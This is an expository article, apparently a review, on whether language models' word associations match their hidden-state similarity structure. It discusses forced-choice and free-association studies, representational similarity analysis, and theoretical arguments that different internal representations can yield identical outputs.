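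No model's average correlation with the human data exceeded 0.38, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97. The human data came from a German study and the models worked with English translations, which may have lowered the agreement. But a second experiment, with 235 abstract words from another study, gave 0.37 for the best model and 0.92 for people. In the first experiment, the models gave too many verbal associations and too few answers about emotions and internal states. Size didn't help. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.20, and the 4-billion version scored 0.27. The models also agreed with one another much better than with people.

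Chlapanis and colleagues consider the gap between models and humans specific to abstract concepts, but their own figures make this doubtful. For concrete words the gap is smaller but still large, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.53 for models and 0.92 for humans.

### The same weights, different answers

A trained model's weights are the fixed numbers that determine how it turns text into hidden states and then into answers. If associations revealed what is stored in those weights, they should stay much the same as long as the weights do.

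The simplest way to change a model's associations is to adjust the sampling temperature. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software draws one at random using those probabilities. At temperature *T*, the software first raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model gives "sand" 60%, "sea" 30% and "towel" 10%, temperature 2 changes these to about 47%, 33% and 19%, and temperature 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. The rescaling happens after the last layer, so the hidden states for the cue are the same at every temperature.

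Rodriguez and colleagues collected responses at four temperatures. The table gives the average number of different first responses per cue, with the typicality score in brackets. People gave an average of 38.4 different first responses per cue, with a typicality score of 1.67.

| Model | 0.3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.9 (1.62) | 14.5 (1.50) | 24.6 (0.97) | 33.8 (0.63) |
| Llama | 1.5 (2.07) | 6.8 (1.81) | 16.5 (1.41) | 27.5 (1.00) |
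| Qwen | 1.1 (2.60) | 1.4 (2.56) | 1.8 (2.52) | 2.6 (2.47) |

Mistral's responses can be about as typical as people's or almost as varied, but not both at the same temperature. Other patterns hardly depend on temperature. In every model, as in people, abstract cues tend to draw more concrete responses, and rare cues tend to draw more common words. These patterns are more likely than the number of different responses to reflect the model itself rather than the temperature.

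Abramski and colleagues did not report the temperature they used for the LLM World of Words, and Rodriguez and colleagues asked for it without success. In the LLM World of Words, Llama gave two and a half times as many different responses as Mistral, but Rodriguez and colleagues found Llama less varied than Mistral at all four temperatures they tested. Temperature may explain part of this disagreement, but the two teams also counted responses differently and ran slightly different versions of the models. Anyone using the norms therefore has reason not to treat the variety of responses as a fixed property of either model.

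The wording of the prompt can matter even more. Song and colleagues repeated their tests with longer instructions and three worked examples. DeepSeek-V3's score for choosing the most related pair rose from 50.5% to 75%, moving it from below all five static embeddings to above them. Qwen3 gained 10 points on this task and GPT-4.1 gained 5.5. The finding that embeddings are better at pairing words therefore depends partly on the use of a short prompt. Temperature made less difference, at most seven points between settings of 0.01 and 1, presumably because these tasks mostly score a model's top choice rather than the spread of its answers. Unlike temperature, a new prompt changes the hidden states, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training.

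A model's answers also depend on the task. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), Suresh and colleagues used three psychological tasks to estimate how people and models organise everyday concepts. The estimates for people were much the same across tasks. A single model's estimates agreed less well with one another, though each was fairly similar to the human result.

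Chlapanis and colleagues found a related contrast in more recent models. They asked the same 21 models to rate nouns on 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, close to the human ceiling of about 0.87. On the 93 words that occurred in both tasks, the models reached 78% of the human ceiling when they rated words and only 32% when they listed properties. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models have information about emotion but don't draw on it as people do when they answer freely, so the lists alone might have suggested that the models lack it. In two Gemma models, they also found internal features that track some human ratings more closely than the models' own ratings do.

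The ratings don't show what kind of information this is. A model could rate "grief" high on emotion because the two words often occur together. But the contrast shows that a free-association task can miss information that appears in the same model's answers when a researcher asks directly.

Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, is different because it changes the weights. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models without it were moderately closer to people in the property task, although they also gave too many verbal associations. The comparison is confounded because untuned models need examples in the prompt to do the task, and the examples can shift the answers. Even without this problem, a difference would not show whether tuning had reorganised the model's concepts or only changed which of them appear in its answers.

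### From similar answers to similar internals

There is good evidence that when many people give the same association for a word, language models usually give it too. Models' associations are also similar enough to people's to predict how pleasant or concrete a word is. But a model's responses are a poor substitute for those of a sample of people, especially for abstract words or when the less common answers matter.

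How closely a model's associations resemble people's tells us little about its internal representations, because either can vary without the other. In the multiple-choice task, the best static embedding chose the most common human response 83% of the time, which is between the scores of Qwen3 and GPT-4.1. A static embedding has no layers of processing, so similar scores can come from very different mechanisms. Conversely, DeepSeek-V3's score on the pairing task went from 51% to 75% without any change to its weights. If those scores had come from two models, a researcher might have concluded that one organised words much more like people do than the other.

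Mistral and Llama, two of the three models in the LLM World of Words, are open, so researchers can compare their associations with their hidden states directly. Outsiders cannot do this for the third, Haiku, because Anthropic does not release the model.

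## Comparing a model's associations with its hidden states

Schiekiera and colleagues compared word associations with hidden states for 5,000 nouns in eight open models, including versions of Mistral and Llama. The models have 7 to 14 billion weights, which is small by current standards. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had made this comparison before using the same model and the same words for both.

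### Two tasks

The nouns are common in a database of word frequencies in film subtitles, and each appears in at least 50 sentences of a large collection of web pages.

In the forced-choice prompt, the model is asked to pick the two of 16 candidates that are "most similar or closely related" to the cue. In the prompt's example, the cue is "dog", the candidates include "banana", "violin", "cat", "leash" and "ceiling", and the answer is "cat, leash". For each cue, the researchers shuffled the other 4,999 nouns and split them into 313 groups, so each of those nouns was a candidate exactly once and each cue had 626 picks.

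In the free-association task, the model receives only the cue and produces five single words. The researchers ran the task 126 times per cue with different random seeds, which gave 630 words per cue, nearly the same number as in forced choice.

In total, the eight models received about 12.5 million forced-choice prompts and 5 million free-association prompts. The models did not always follow the instructions. For example, rnj-1, from Essential AI, gave a valid answer to only 62% of its forced-choice prompts at the first attempt. After each invalid answer, the researchers sent a correction and tried again, up to five times. After these retries, an average of 610 of the 626 picks per cue were usable.

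The answers go into a cue–response matrix, a table with a row for each cue and a column for each response. In the forced-choice table, every cell is 1 or 0 because the model had only one chance to pick each noun for each cue. Two cues count as similar if their rows have a high cosine similarity. When two rows contain the same number of ones, the cosine is the share of picks they have in common. If "dog" and "wolf" have 626 picks each and share 313, their similarity is 0.5. Before computing the cosines for the main comparison, Schiekiera and colleagues reweighted both tables with positive pointwise mutual information, which gives little weight to responses that the model produces for almost every cue.

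### Finding the same words inside the model

Schiekiera and colleagues tried four ways of giving a noun a context. In the first, they averaged the noun's hidden states over 50 natural sentences from the web that contained it. The other three used a single prompt each: a question such as "What is the meaning of the word dog?", the forced-choice instructions without the list of candidates, and the free-association instructions. When a noun had several tokens, they averaged the tokens' hidden states. They used the hidden states from every layer except the input vectors, which do not yet depend on the context.

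Raw hidden states are hard to compare by cosine because they all point in roughly the same direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "dog" is (10, 1), "cat" is (10, 2) and "violin" is (10, −3). The cosine is 0.995 for "dog" and "cat" and 0.92 for "dog" and "violin", so all three words look similar. This is because they share a first coordinate of 10, which doesn't distinguish them. Mean-centring removes it by subtracting the average vector, here (10, 0), from each word, which leaves (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, −3). The cosine is then 1 for "dog" and "cat" and −1 for "dog" and "violin". Schiekiera and colleagues centred the hidden states separately for each model, layer and kind of text.

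### Representational similarity analysis

A row of the forced-choice table has 5,000 entries and a hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096, and no entry in one corresponds to any particular entry in the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, avoids the problem by comparing similarities instead of vectors. If *a* is the similarity of a pair of words in the answers and *b* is the similarity of the same pair in the hidden states, the RSA score is the ordinary Pearson correlation over all pairs:

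r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √[ Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)² ]

Here ā and b̄ are the averages of *a* and *b*. The table shows an invented example with four words, which make six pairs. Both columns of similarities average 0.3.

| Pair | Answers (a) | Hidden states (b) | a − ā | b − b̄ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| dog–piano | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.02 |
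| dog–violin | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.02 |
| wolf–piano | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| wolf–violin | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.06 |
| piano–violin | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The products add up to 0.32. The squared differences add up to 0.52 for the answers and 0.34 for the hidden states, so r = 0.32 / √(0.52 × 0.34) = 0.76. In both the answers and the hidden states, the animals are close to each other and so are the instruments, but which of these pairs is closer differs between the two.

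Schiekiera and colleagues sampled 500,000 of the about 12.5 million possible pairs of 5,000 nouns. Nearly all of these pairs are barely related, like "wolf" and "piano", so the RSA score depends heavily on faint differences between such words. To look at close relations separately, the researchers also listed each noun's nearest neighbours in the answers and in the hidden states, and counted how many appear in both lists. By chance, two lists of five would overlap by 0.1% and two lists of 200 by 4%.

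### How well the answers match

Schiekiera and colleagues compared the hidden states with three sets of similarities besides the two from the answers. The first comes from FastText, a set of static embeddings trained on web text. The second comes from BERT, an older language model from Google, using each noun's last-layer hidden state in the phrase "This is a [noun]". The third is the cross-model consensus, which averages the hidden-state similarities of the other seven models over all their layers. The correlations in the table are averages over models and layers.

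| Compared with the hidden states | Correlation, natural sentences | Correlation, three prompts | Correlation, overall | Overlap of 5 nearest | Overlap of 200 nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other seven models | 0.57 | 0.79–0.80 | 0.74 | 51% | 56% |
| Forced choice | 0.35 | 0.43–0.46 | 0.43 | 20% | 29% |
| FastText | 0.15 | 0.21–0.22 | 0.20 | 15% | 21% |
| Free association | 0.14 | 0.18–0.20 | 0.18 | 18% | below 18% |
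| BERT | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 16% | 19% |

A model's forced-choice answers clearly correspond to its hidden states, and more closely than either text baseline does. Overall, free association does no better than FastText, which contains no information about the particular model. But free association identifies a noun's five nearest neighbours in the hidden states almost as well as forced choice does, and better than both baselines, though it is a poor guide to more distant relations.

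Models differ widely around these averages. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between forced-choice answers and hidden states is 0.08 when the hidden states come from natural sentences and 0.42 to 0.45 when they come from prompts, even though the answers are the same. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation is almost the same for both kinds of text (0.51 to 0.53). For Mistral-7B and rnj-1, it is higher with natural sentences than with prompts. Testing only Qwen on natural sentences would therefore have suggested almost no relationship between a model's answers and its hidden states, although even there the correlation reaches 0.41 at Qwen's best layer.

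The correlation with forced choice is highest around layers 10 and 11 for the two task prompts, but peaks much later, at layer 42, for natural sentences. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that a prompt about a single word puts the model into a "meaning-focused" mode early on, whereas averaging over many sentences mixes senses and topics and dilutes information about the word itself. The exact location of the late peak is not very reliable, because Gemma is the only one of the eight models with that many layers, so the figure describes one model. Similarly, the consensus fits best at layer 33, which is the first layer that the four shallower models lack. The neighbour lists show the same pattern with a smaller gap, peaking at about layer 23 for natural sentences and layers 8 to 12 for prompts.

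Measuring similarity with cosines may cause some of the mismatch between models' answers and their hidden states. Capone, Auriemma and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Disambiguation*, asked instruction-tuned models to rate how similar an ambiguous word's meanings are in two sentences. The ratings agreed moderately with people's, but not with the cosines between the models' own vectors for the word. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, propose an explanation based on three models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-32B. The hidden states for "mouse" the animal and "mouse" the device, for example, differ most in the middle layers and then converge, while the model's predictions for the next word grow further apart. Copying a late hidden state from one sentence into the other changed the predictions accordingly,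 so the late layers still encoded the distinction and the model still used it, even though cosines didn't show it well.

Some of the examples are less convincing than others. In the pair "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", the word that clarifies the meaning of "bank" comes after it. These models compute each hidden state only from the text up to that point, so the hidden state at "bank" is the same in both sentences. Examples such as "wireless mouse" don't have this problem, because the clarifying word comes first.

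### Why forced choice does better

Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the advantage of forced choice to how full its table is. If each cue's 626 picks were random, any two cues would still share about 78 of them. A pair can therefore share more or fewer than that, which lets the table record that "dog" is slightly closer to "violin" than to "tax". Most trials contribute this kind of information. Even if 50 of the nouns are closely related to "dog", at least 263 of its 313 groups contain none of them, and the model has to choose between words like "tango" and "ceiling".

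In free association, the models gave an average of only about 22 different words per cue, out of more than 18,000 in total. "Dog" probably shares no responses with "violin" or with "tax", so both pairs get a similarity of 0, whatever their hidden states look like. Because RSA scores depend mostly on such pairs, these zeros lower free association's RSA scores a lot but have little effect among close neighbours, which is the pattern in the results.

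The effect of compression further supports this explanation. The free-association table matches the hidden states better after singular value decomposition reduces it to a few hundred dimensions. Compression similarly let latent semantic analysis connect words that rarely appeared in the same passage. Compressing the forced-choice table, which has few gaps to fill, makes little difference.

But the two tasks differ in other ways, whose effects the experiment doesn't separate. The forced-choice prompt calls for similar or related words, which is close to what a cosine between hidden states is supposed to measure. Free association calls for whatever comes to mind, so the model may answer "beach" with "sand" even though the two aren't similar. Forced choice also used two and a half times as many prompts and took the model's most likely answer in most trials, whereas free association sampled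 answers at random. A free-association study with ten times as many responses might narrow the gap, though probably not by much if a model keeps repeating the same 22 words.

### Why the other models do better still

The consensus baseline comes from a broader idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that neural networks represent things in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if one network learns from text and another from images. Huh and colleagues suggested that the networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality. If language models share most of their similarity geometry (the pattern of similarities between all pairs of words), then a match between one model's answers and its hidden states might show only that both follow the common pattern. This is why the baseline uses the other seven models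 for comparison.

Much of the evidence for the hypothesis depends on how researchers measure similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways unrelated networks can look alike. First, several popular measures give a positive score to independent sets of vectors, and the score grows with the number of entries per vector relative to the number of items. Larger models have longer vectors, so they seem to agree more. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. For two 40-layer networks, that match is the highest of 1,600 scores and may be high by chance.

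To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items so that, for example, one network's vector for a dog is paired with the other's vector for a teapot. They repeat this many times and count only the part of the original score that exceeds nearly all of the shuffled scores. After this correction, the convergence in measures of overall geometry largely disappears. Networks still agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are. Most of this evidence comes from comparing vision models with language models.

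Neither problem explains the correlation of 0.74 that Schiekiera and colleagues found between language models. A Pearson correlation over pairs of words averages zero when the words are shuffled, however long the vectors are, and the researchers averaged over layers instead of picking the best one. The models' neighbour lists also overlap by more than half, whereas chance would give a few per cent at most, so these eight models do arrange common nouns in much the same way.

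Shared architecture and shared text are simpler explanations for this similarity than convergence on reality. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models are more similar to one another than trained ones, with scores of 0.864 and 0.612 on a common measure. Gröger and colleagues found that this measure gives inflated scores, so the exact figures may be unreliable, but the similarity between untrained models cannot come from knowledge of reality, because their weights are still random. Schiekiera and colleagues did not use untrained models as a baseline.

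Text statistics alone could also explain much of the similarity between a model's associations and its hidden states. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) studies artificial languages that share the upper levels of their grammar and differ in the lower ones. The similarities it derives for them approximately match measurements on real language models, although the artificial languages don't describe anything. FastText, which also learned from text, correlates with the hidden states at only 0.20, but this doesn't put an upper limit on what text statistics can explain. FastText blends all of a noun's senses and contexts, and it is only one of many ways to summarise a body of text.

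The comparison between 0.74 and 0.43 also somewhat favors the consensus. The consensus uses hidden states from the same texts, processed in the same way, as those of the model under study, and averages them over seven models and more than 200 layers. With the forced-choice table, the same geometry has to be reconstructed from yes-or-no picks. One would therefore expect the consensus to score higher even if the answers faithfully reflected the model's internal representations.

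### What a model's own answers add

The more useful question is whether the answers improve a prediction that already uses the other models. To find out, Schiekiera and colleagues predicted each model's hidden-state similarities from FastText, BERT and the consensus, and then added the two sets of answers. They used ridge regression, which gives each predictor a weight, as a linear probe does, and penalises large weights. They fitted the weights on pairs drawn from 4,000 of the nouns and tested them on all 499,500 pairs among the remaining 1,000. (Here they used the raw counts, because pointwise mutual information would have let the counts for the test words affect the training data.)

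Without the answers, the prediction explains 56.9% of the variance in the hidden-state similarities, and adding both sets of answers raises this to 58.7%, a gain of 1.8 percentage points. This is inconsistent with the stated average gains, which are 2.2 points for forced choice alone and 0.2 for free association alone. The gains for individual models in the appendix match the stated gains rather than the totals, averaging 2.2 points for the two tasks together, 2.2 for forced choice and 0.2 for free association. In a repeat of the analysis without mean-centring, the mismatch is in the other direction, since the totals differ by 1.0 point while the stated gain from forced choice is 0.4. The totals and the gains probably average over layers or prompts in different ways. With either set of figures from the main analysis, the answers account for 4% to 5% of the variance that the other predictors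 leave unexplained, and practically all of that comes from forced choice.

The following table shows the variance explained in each model, averaged over layers, without and with the answers.

| Model | Natural sentences, without | Natural sentences, with | Three prompts, without | Three prompts, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 44% | 76% | 77% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 43% | 64% | 66% |
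| rnj-1 | 28% | 38% | 57% | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 34% | 47% | 48% |
| phi-4 | 53% | 55% | 71% | 72% |
| Falcon3-10B | 61% | 62% | 63% | 64% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 50% | 51% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9% | 9% | 70% | 70% |

When the hidden states come from prompts, the model's own answers add less than one point on average. The study's best prediction, which explains 84% of the variance for one layer of Llama, is equally good without them. When the hidden states come from natural sentences, the answers add 13 points for Llama and Gemma and 10 for rnj-1. In these cases the other models predict the hidden states poorly, and the model's own answers make up part of the shortfall. For Qwen, neither the other models nor its own answers help.

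This is the study's best evidence for specificity, the claim that a match goes beyond what text statistics and other models predict. It isn't conclusive, because forced-choice answers may be a good measure of how related two nouns are, whichever model gives them. Llama's answers might then improve the prediction for Gemma as much as Gemma's own answers do. The regression doesn't test this, since none of its predictors uses the other models' answers.

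The gain also depends on mean-centring. Without it, forced choice adds only 0.4 points on average, a drop of four fifths, and free association adds nothing. The result is therefore not very robust, although there are good reasons to centre the hidden states and doing so makes the predictions more accurate overall.

### Limits of the comparison

The study uses only common English nouns, so its results may not hold for verbs, adjectives, rare words or other languages. It also covers only instruction-tuned models, which follow forced-choice prompts well but may have hidden states unlike those of models without that training.

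The picks depend on which candidates share a group. If "wolf", "puppy" and "cat" are in the same group for "dog", the model has to leave one out, and the table records that noun as no more related to "dog" than "ceiling" is. A different shuffle would separate them. Larger groups or a different number of picks would also change the table. With 313 groups per cue, these effects partly cancel out, but they still add noise unrelated to the model.

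The forced-choice results support correspondence well and specificity weakly. Being correlational, they don't test use at all.

### What would carry over to closed models

In their summary for general readers, Schiekiera and colleagues mention the many systems whose internals are not public, and write that careful tests can "recover meaningful internal structure from these systems using only their outputs". The method would certainly run on such a model, because it needs only the words of the answers. Many earlier attempts to reconstruct a model's internals relied on the probabilities behind the answers, which companies often withhold. However, all eight models in the study are open, because checking the result requires the hidden states, so the claim is an extrapolation for closed models.

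The extrapolation could be too cautious. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) compared language models with human judgments of word similarity. The hidden states of even small models matched the human judgments well. The models' answers improved with size, but only the largest models' answers matched the judgments as well as the hidden states did. Small models apparently contain information that they don't use in their answers. If so, the leading commercial models, which are probably much larger than the ones tested here, might give answers that match their hidden states better than 0.43.

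Collecting one model's associations takes 1.565 million forced-choice prompts, not counting retries. Each prompt is a little over 200 tokens long, most of it instructions, so the model has to process more than 300 million tokens. The number of prompts grows with the square of the vocabulary, because every noun has to be a candidate for every other. Twice as many nouns would take four times as many prompts, while 500 nouns would take only 16,000. But with 500 nouns, each cue would have only 64 picks, and the similarities would be much coarser.

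Researchers can also avoid asking about every pair by using an odd-one-out task, in which the model sees three items and names the one that fits least. A set of 1,854 items has about 1.06 billion possible triplets, but a small sample is enough to fit a vector for each item that reproduces the choices. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues that used 4.7 million such judgments, fewer than one in 200 of the possible ones, from people and from two commercial models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. The resulting vectors had 66 dimensions, many of them easy to interpret, such as whether an item is related to animals. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) used the same kind of task even for models whose hidden states were available, partly because hidden states are hard to compare across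 model families. However, vectors fitted this way summarise a model's answers, not its hidden states, as do the networks built from the LLM World of Words. Schiekiera and colleagues list three-item comparisons among the tasks that researchers should test against hidden states next.

To get the best guess at how a closed model arranges common nouns, a researcher could average the hidden-state similarities of open models instead of prompting the closed one. If the closed model resembles the open models as much as they resemble one another, this guess would correlate with its hidden states at about 0.74, compared with 0.43 for more than a million forced-choice answers. But the guess would be the same for every closed model, and researchers usually study a particular model to learn how it differs from others. Those differences have also been the hardest thing to recover from the answers so far.

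## How different internal structures can produce the same associations

Anyone who reconstructs a closed model's internal structure from its answers assumes that a different structure would have given different answers. Psychologists have argued about this assumption for decades, because they too have to infer mental structure from people's answers.

### Two explanations of how people name animals

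In a semantic fluency task, people name as many members of a category as they can in a few minutes. The names come in bursts. Someone might quickly say "dog, cat, hamster", pause, then say "giraffe, lion". In 2012, Thomas Hills, Michael Jones and Peter Todd compared this with how animals look for food in patches. An animal does best if it leaves a patch when its rate of finding food there drops to the average for the whole area. The 141 people in their experiment, who named animals for three minutes, seemed to follow a similar rule. The last word before a switch to a new group took about as long as that person's average word. The first word of the new group took longer, and the second much less time. People who departed further from the rule named fewer animals.

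Hills, Jones and Todd concluded that people search memory strategically. Their model searches word vectors that a program called BEAGLE learned from text, and switches to a different cue when nearby words run out.

In *Random Walks on Semantic Networks Can Resemble Optimal Foraging*, Abbott, Austerweil and Griffiths (2015) obtained the same pattern without any strategy. They turned the University of South Florida norms into a network of 5,018 words, including 165 usable animal names. A simulated walk started at "animal" and followed links at random. The number of steps between one new animal and the next represented the response time. If the walk goes "dog", "cat", "dog", "mouse", "mouse" takes two steps because the return to "dog" adds no new name. All four versions of the walk reproduced the slow first word, the fast second word and the lower totals for walks that departed from the rule.

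A random walk based on BEAGLE's similarities did not reproduce the timing. Abbott and colleagues attribute the difference to clustering, because animals that people tend to name together are close to each other in the association network, but much less clearly so in BEAGLE. A walk that used only a list of which animals belong to the same group also reproduced the timing.

Jones, Hills and Todd, in *Hidden Processes in Structural Representations*, replied that free association is itself a behaviour that needs explaining. A table of how often people say "cat" in response to "dog" already contains much of the information needed to predict how often they say "cat" after "dog" when listing animals. In the extreme case, a psychologist could store the animal-listing data as the model's "memory" and predict them perfectly without explaining anything. They call this a Turk problem, after the 18th-century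 chess machine with a man inside. As a fairer test, they propose building a network and a set of vectors from the same text and trying both kinds of search on each.

This criticism is persuasive, and it also applies to networks built from a language model's answers. When Abramski and colleagues used such networks to predict priming, they too predicted one behaviour from a similar one. But the criticism does not show that people search strategically. *Simple Search Algorithms on Semantic Networks Learned from Language Use* (2016) reports that a random walk produces the human pattern on two networks built without association data, one learned from text and the other made from existing word vectors. Moore (2025), in *Optimal Foraging in Memory Retrieval*, found that modern embeddings can approximate the human pattern without complicated rules for accepting each step. Moore counts this in favour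 of Hills and his co-authors, although they had rejected a plain random walk.

### Anderson's argument

Abbott and colleagues present the dispute as an example of a problem that Anderson (1978) described in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*. Psychologists at the time disagreed about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as propositions, which are abstract statements about what is where. Anderson argued that behaviour alone could not settle this, because an experiment always tests a representation together with a process that operates on it, and a change in one can offset a change in the other.

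Two hypothetical programs can store words differently and still produce the same associations. Program A stores "dog" as 1, "wolf" as 2, "violin" as 8 and "piano" as 9, and answers each cue with the word whose number is closest. Program B is the same except that it stores "violin" as 2 and "wolf" as 8, and treats every 2 as an 8 and every 8 as a 2 when it compares numbers. Both programs answer "dog" with "wolf" and "violin" with "piano". Someone who saw only the answers would have no reason to suspect that B stores "dog" next to "violin".

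Anderson proved a general version. Let *E* be the process that encodes a stimulus, *T* the process that transforms the resulting internal state, and *D* the process that turns the final state into a response. Let *f* translate each internal state of the first system into a state of the second, as the swap of 2 and 8 does. The second system then uses these processes:

E* = f E  T* = f T f⁻¹  D* = D f⁻¹

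The second system's response, read from right to left, is D f⁻¹ f T f⁻¹ f E. Each f⁻¹ cancels the *f* next to it, leaving D T E, the first system's response. The two systems go through corresponding steps, so their response times can also match if the second system does its extra translating fast enough.

The proof requires that *f* has a computable inverse and never maps two different states of the first system to the same state. A program that stored both "dog" and "wolf" only as "animal" could not copy A, because it could not answer "dog" with "wolf" and "wolf" with "dog". So behaviour can rule out representations that lose a distinction the answers depend on.

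Anderson applied the argument to an experiment in which people judge whether a tilted letter is normal or a mirror image. One model stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares and rotates the grid in small steps. Another stores a list of lines and angles and changes the number for the letter's orientation in equally small steps. Both predict slower answers for letters that are tilted further. The first model seems more natural only because we expect a picture to rotate gradually and a number to change at once, which is an assumption about the process rather than about how the letter is stored.

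Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected that the theorem does not support such a broad conclusion. Different representations can lead to qualitatively different performance, and a model that can be made to fit the data deserves less credibility than the model the data originally supported. Zenon Pylyshyn, another participant in the debate, pointed to evidence about how much harder some problems are for a system than others, which *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* calls "relative complexity evidence". For instance, program B performs an extra step, so if it took no longer than program A to answer, one would have to assume, without independent reason, that B works faster.

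These objections show that some of the equivalent models are much less plausible than others, and Anderson largely accepted this. He thought researchers might be able to use parsimony and efficiency to determine whether people use one kind of internal code or several, but not what the codes are like. He also made an exception for "decisive physiological data", which he didn't expect soon. Researchers have the equivalent of such data for open language models, so his argument applies mainly to closed models and to studies of open models that use only their answers.

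### Identical outputs from different hidden states

In a neural network, the compensating change can be as simple as multiplying by a matrix. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks with two layers of weights and no other operations. The first layer multiplies an input *x* by a matrix W₁ to give the hidden state, and the second multiplies the hidden state by W₂ to give the output. Now choose any invertible matrix A and replace W₁ with A W₁ and W₂ with W₂ A⁻¹. The new output is

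W₂ A⁻¹ A W₁ x = W₂ W₁ x,

which is the old one. But every hidden state *h* has become A *h*.

In the following invented example, each hidden state has two numbers, and the outputs are scores for two possible responses, "fur" and "string". The matrix A has rows (1, 0) and (0, 9), so it multiplies the second number of each hidden state by 9. Its inverse, A⁻¹, divides the second weight for each response by 9.

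| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state for "dog" | (3, 1) | (3, 9) |
| Hidden state for "wolf" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Hidden state for "violin" | (0, 1) | (0, 9) |
| Weights for "fur" | (2, −1) | (2, −1/9) |
| Weights for "string" | (−1, 3) | (−1, 1/3) |
| Scores for "dog" | 5 and 0 | 5 and 0 |
| Scores for "wolf" | 2 and −1 | 2 and −1 |
| Scores for "violin" | −1 and 3 | −1 and 3 |
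| Cosine, dog–wolf | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Cosine, dog–violin | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Cosine, wolf–violin | 0 | 0 |

Both networks score "fur" highest for the animals and "string" highest for the violin, and their scores are identical. But "dog" is close to "wolf" in the first network and to "violin" in the second. In a representational similarity analysis, the two sets of cosines have a correlation of only 0.14. No association task could distinguish these networks, because every method of collecting answers starts from the same scores.

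Braun and colleagues worked out the full set of weights that solve a given task equally well. In most of these solutions, the hidden states can take almost any form. In one network, which had learned to place items in a hierarchy, they arranged the hidden states in the shape of an elephant without changing the outputs. In a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits, they changed the hidden states for 1,024 images until the activations together resembled a picture of two elephants, and the network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

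However, the similarities between hidden states are the same in every solution where the hidden states and the second layer's weights are as small as the task allows, measured by the sum of their squares. These solutions differ only by rotations and reflections of the hidden states, which don't change cosines. In the hierarchy task, these solutions give similar hidden states to items that are close in the hierarchy. Keeping both layers' weights small also fixes the similarities, but to a somewhat different pattern that partly reflects the inputs. Representational similarity analysis is therefore a reliable way to tell whether two networks compute the same thing only if both networks' solutions are constrained in the same way.

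Resistance to noise in the weights pushes a network towards these solutions, but good performance on new examples and resistance to noise in the inputs do not. Apart from scaling constants, the expected error from noise in the weights grows with the sum of squares that these solutions minimise. In the example, that sum is 12 + 15 = 27 for the first network and 172 + 5 = 177 for the second, so small random changes to the weights would increase the second network's error far more. Ordinary training may favour the less fragile kind. Braun and colleagues trained the digit network from small random weights, and its hidden states reflected the classes until the researchers rearranged those states.

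The match between forced-choice answers and hidden states in real models is therefore an empirical finding that could have turned out otherwise. It probably depends on which of the many possible solutions training produces, and it might not hold for models trained differently.

### What identical probabilities imply

A language model's last step resembles the second layer of these networks. If *x* is the text so far, the model computes a final hidden state f(x), multiplies it by a vector g(y) for each possible next token *y*, and converts the results into probabilities:

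p(y | x) = exp( f(x) · g(y) ) / Σ exp( f(x) · g(y′) )

The sum runs over all tokens y′. Suppose two models of this form have M numbers in each final hidden state and give every token the same probability after every text. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that the models' final hidden states are then related by f′(x) = A f(x), where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for all texts.

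The theorem requires both models to meet a condition called diversity. In each model, there must be M pairs of tokens for which the differences g(y₁) − g(y₂) are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This takes at least M + 1 tokens, and a model like GPT-2 has more than enough, with about 50,000. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) state a version in which only one of the models has to meet the condition, but that model's final hidden states must also vary in all M dimensions.

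The proof starts by dividing the probability of one token by that of another. This cancels the sum, and the logarithm of the ratio is (g(y₁) − g(y₂)) · f(x). If the two models assign the same probabilities, this number is the same in both for every pair of tokens. M suitable pairs therefore give M linear equations that connect f(x) with f′(x), and diversity guarantees that these equations can be solved.

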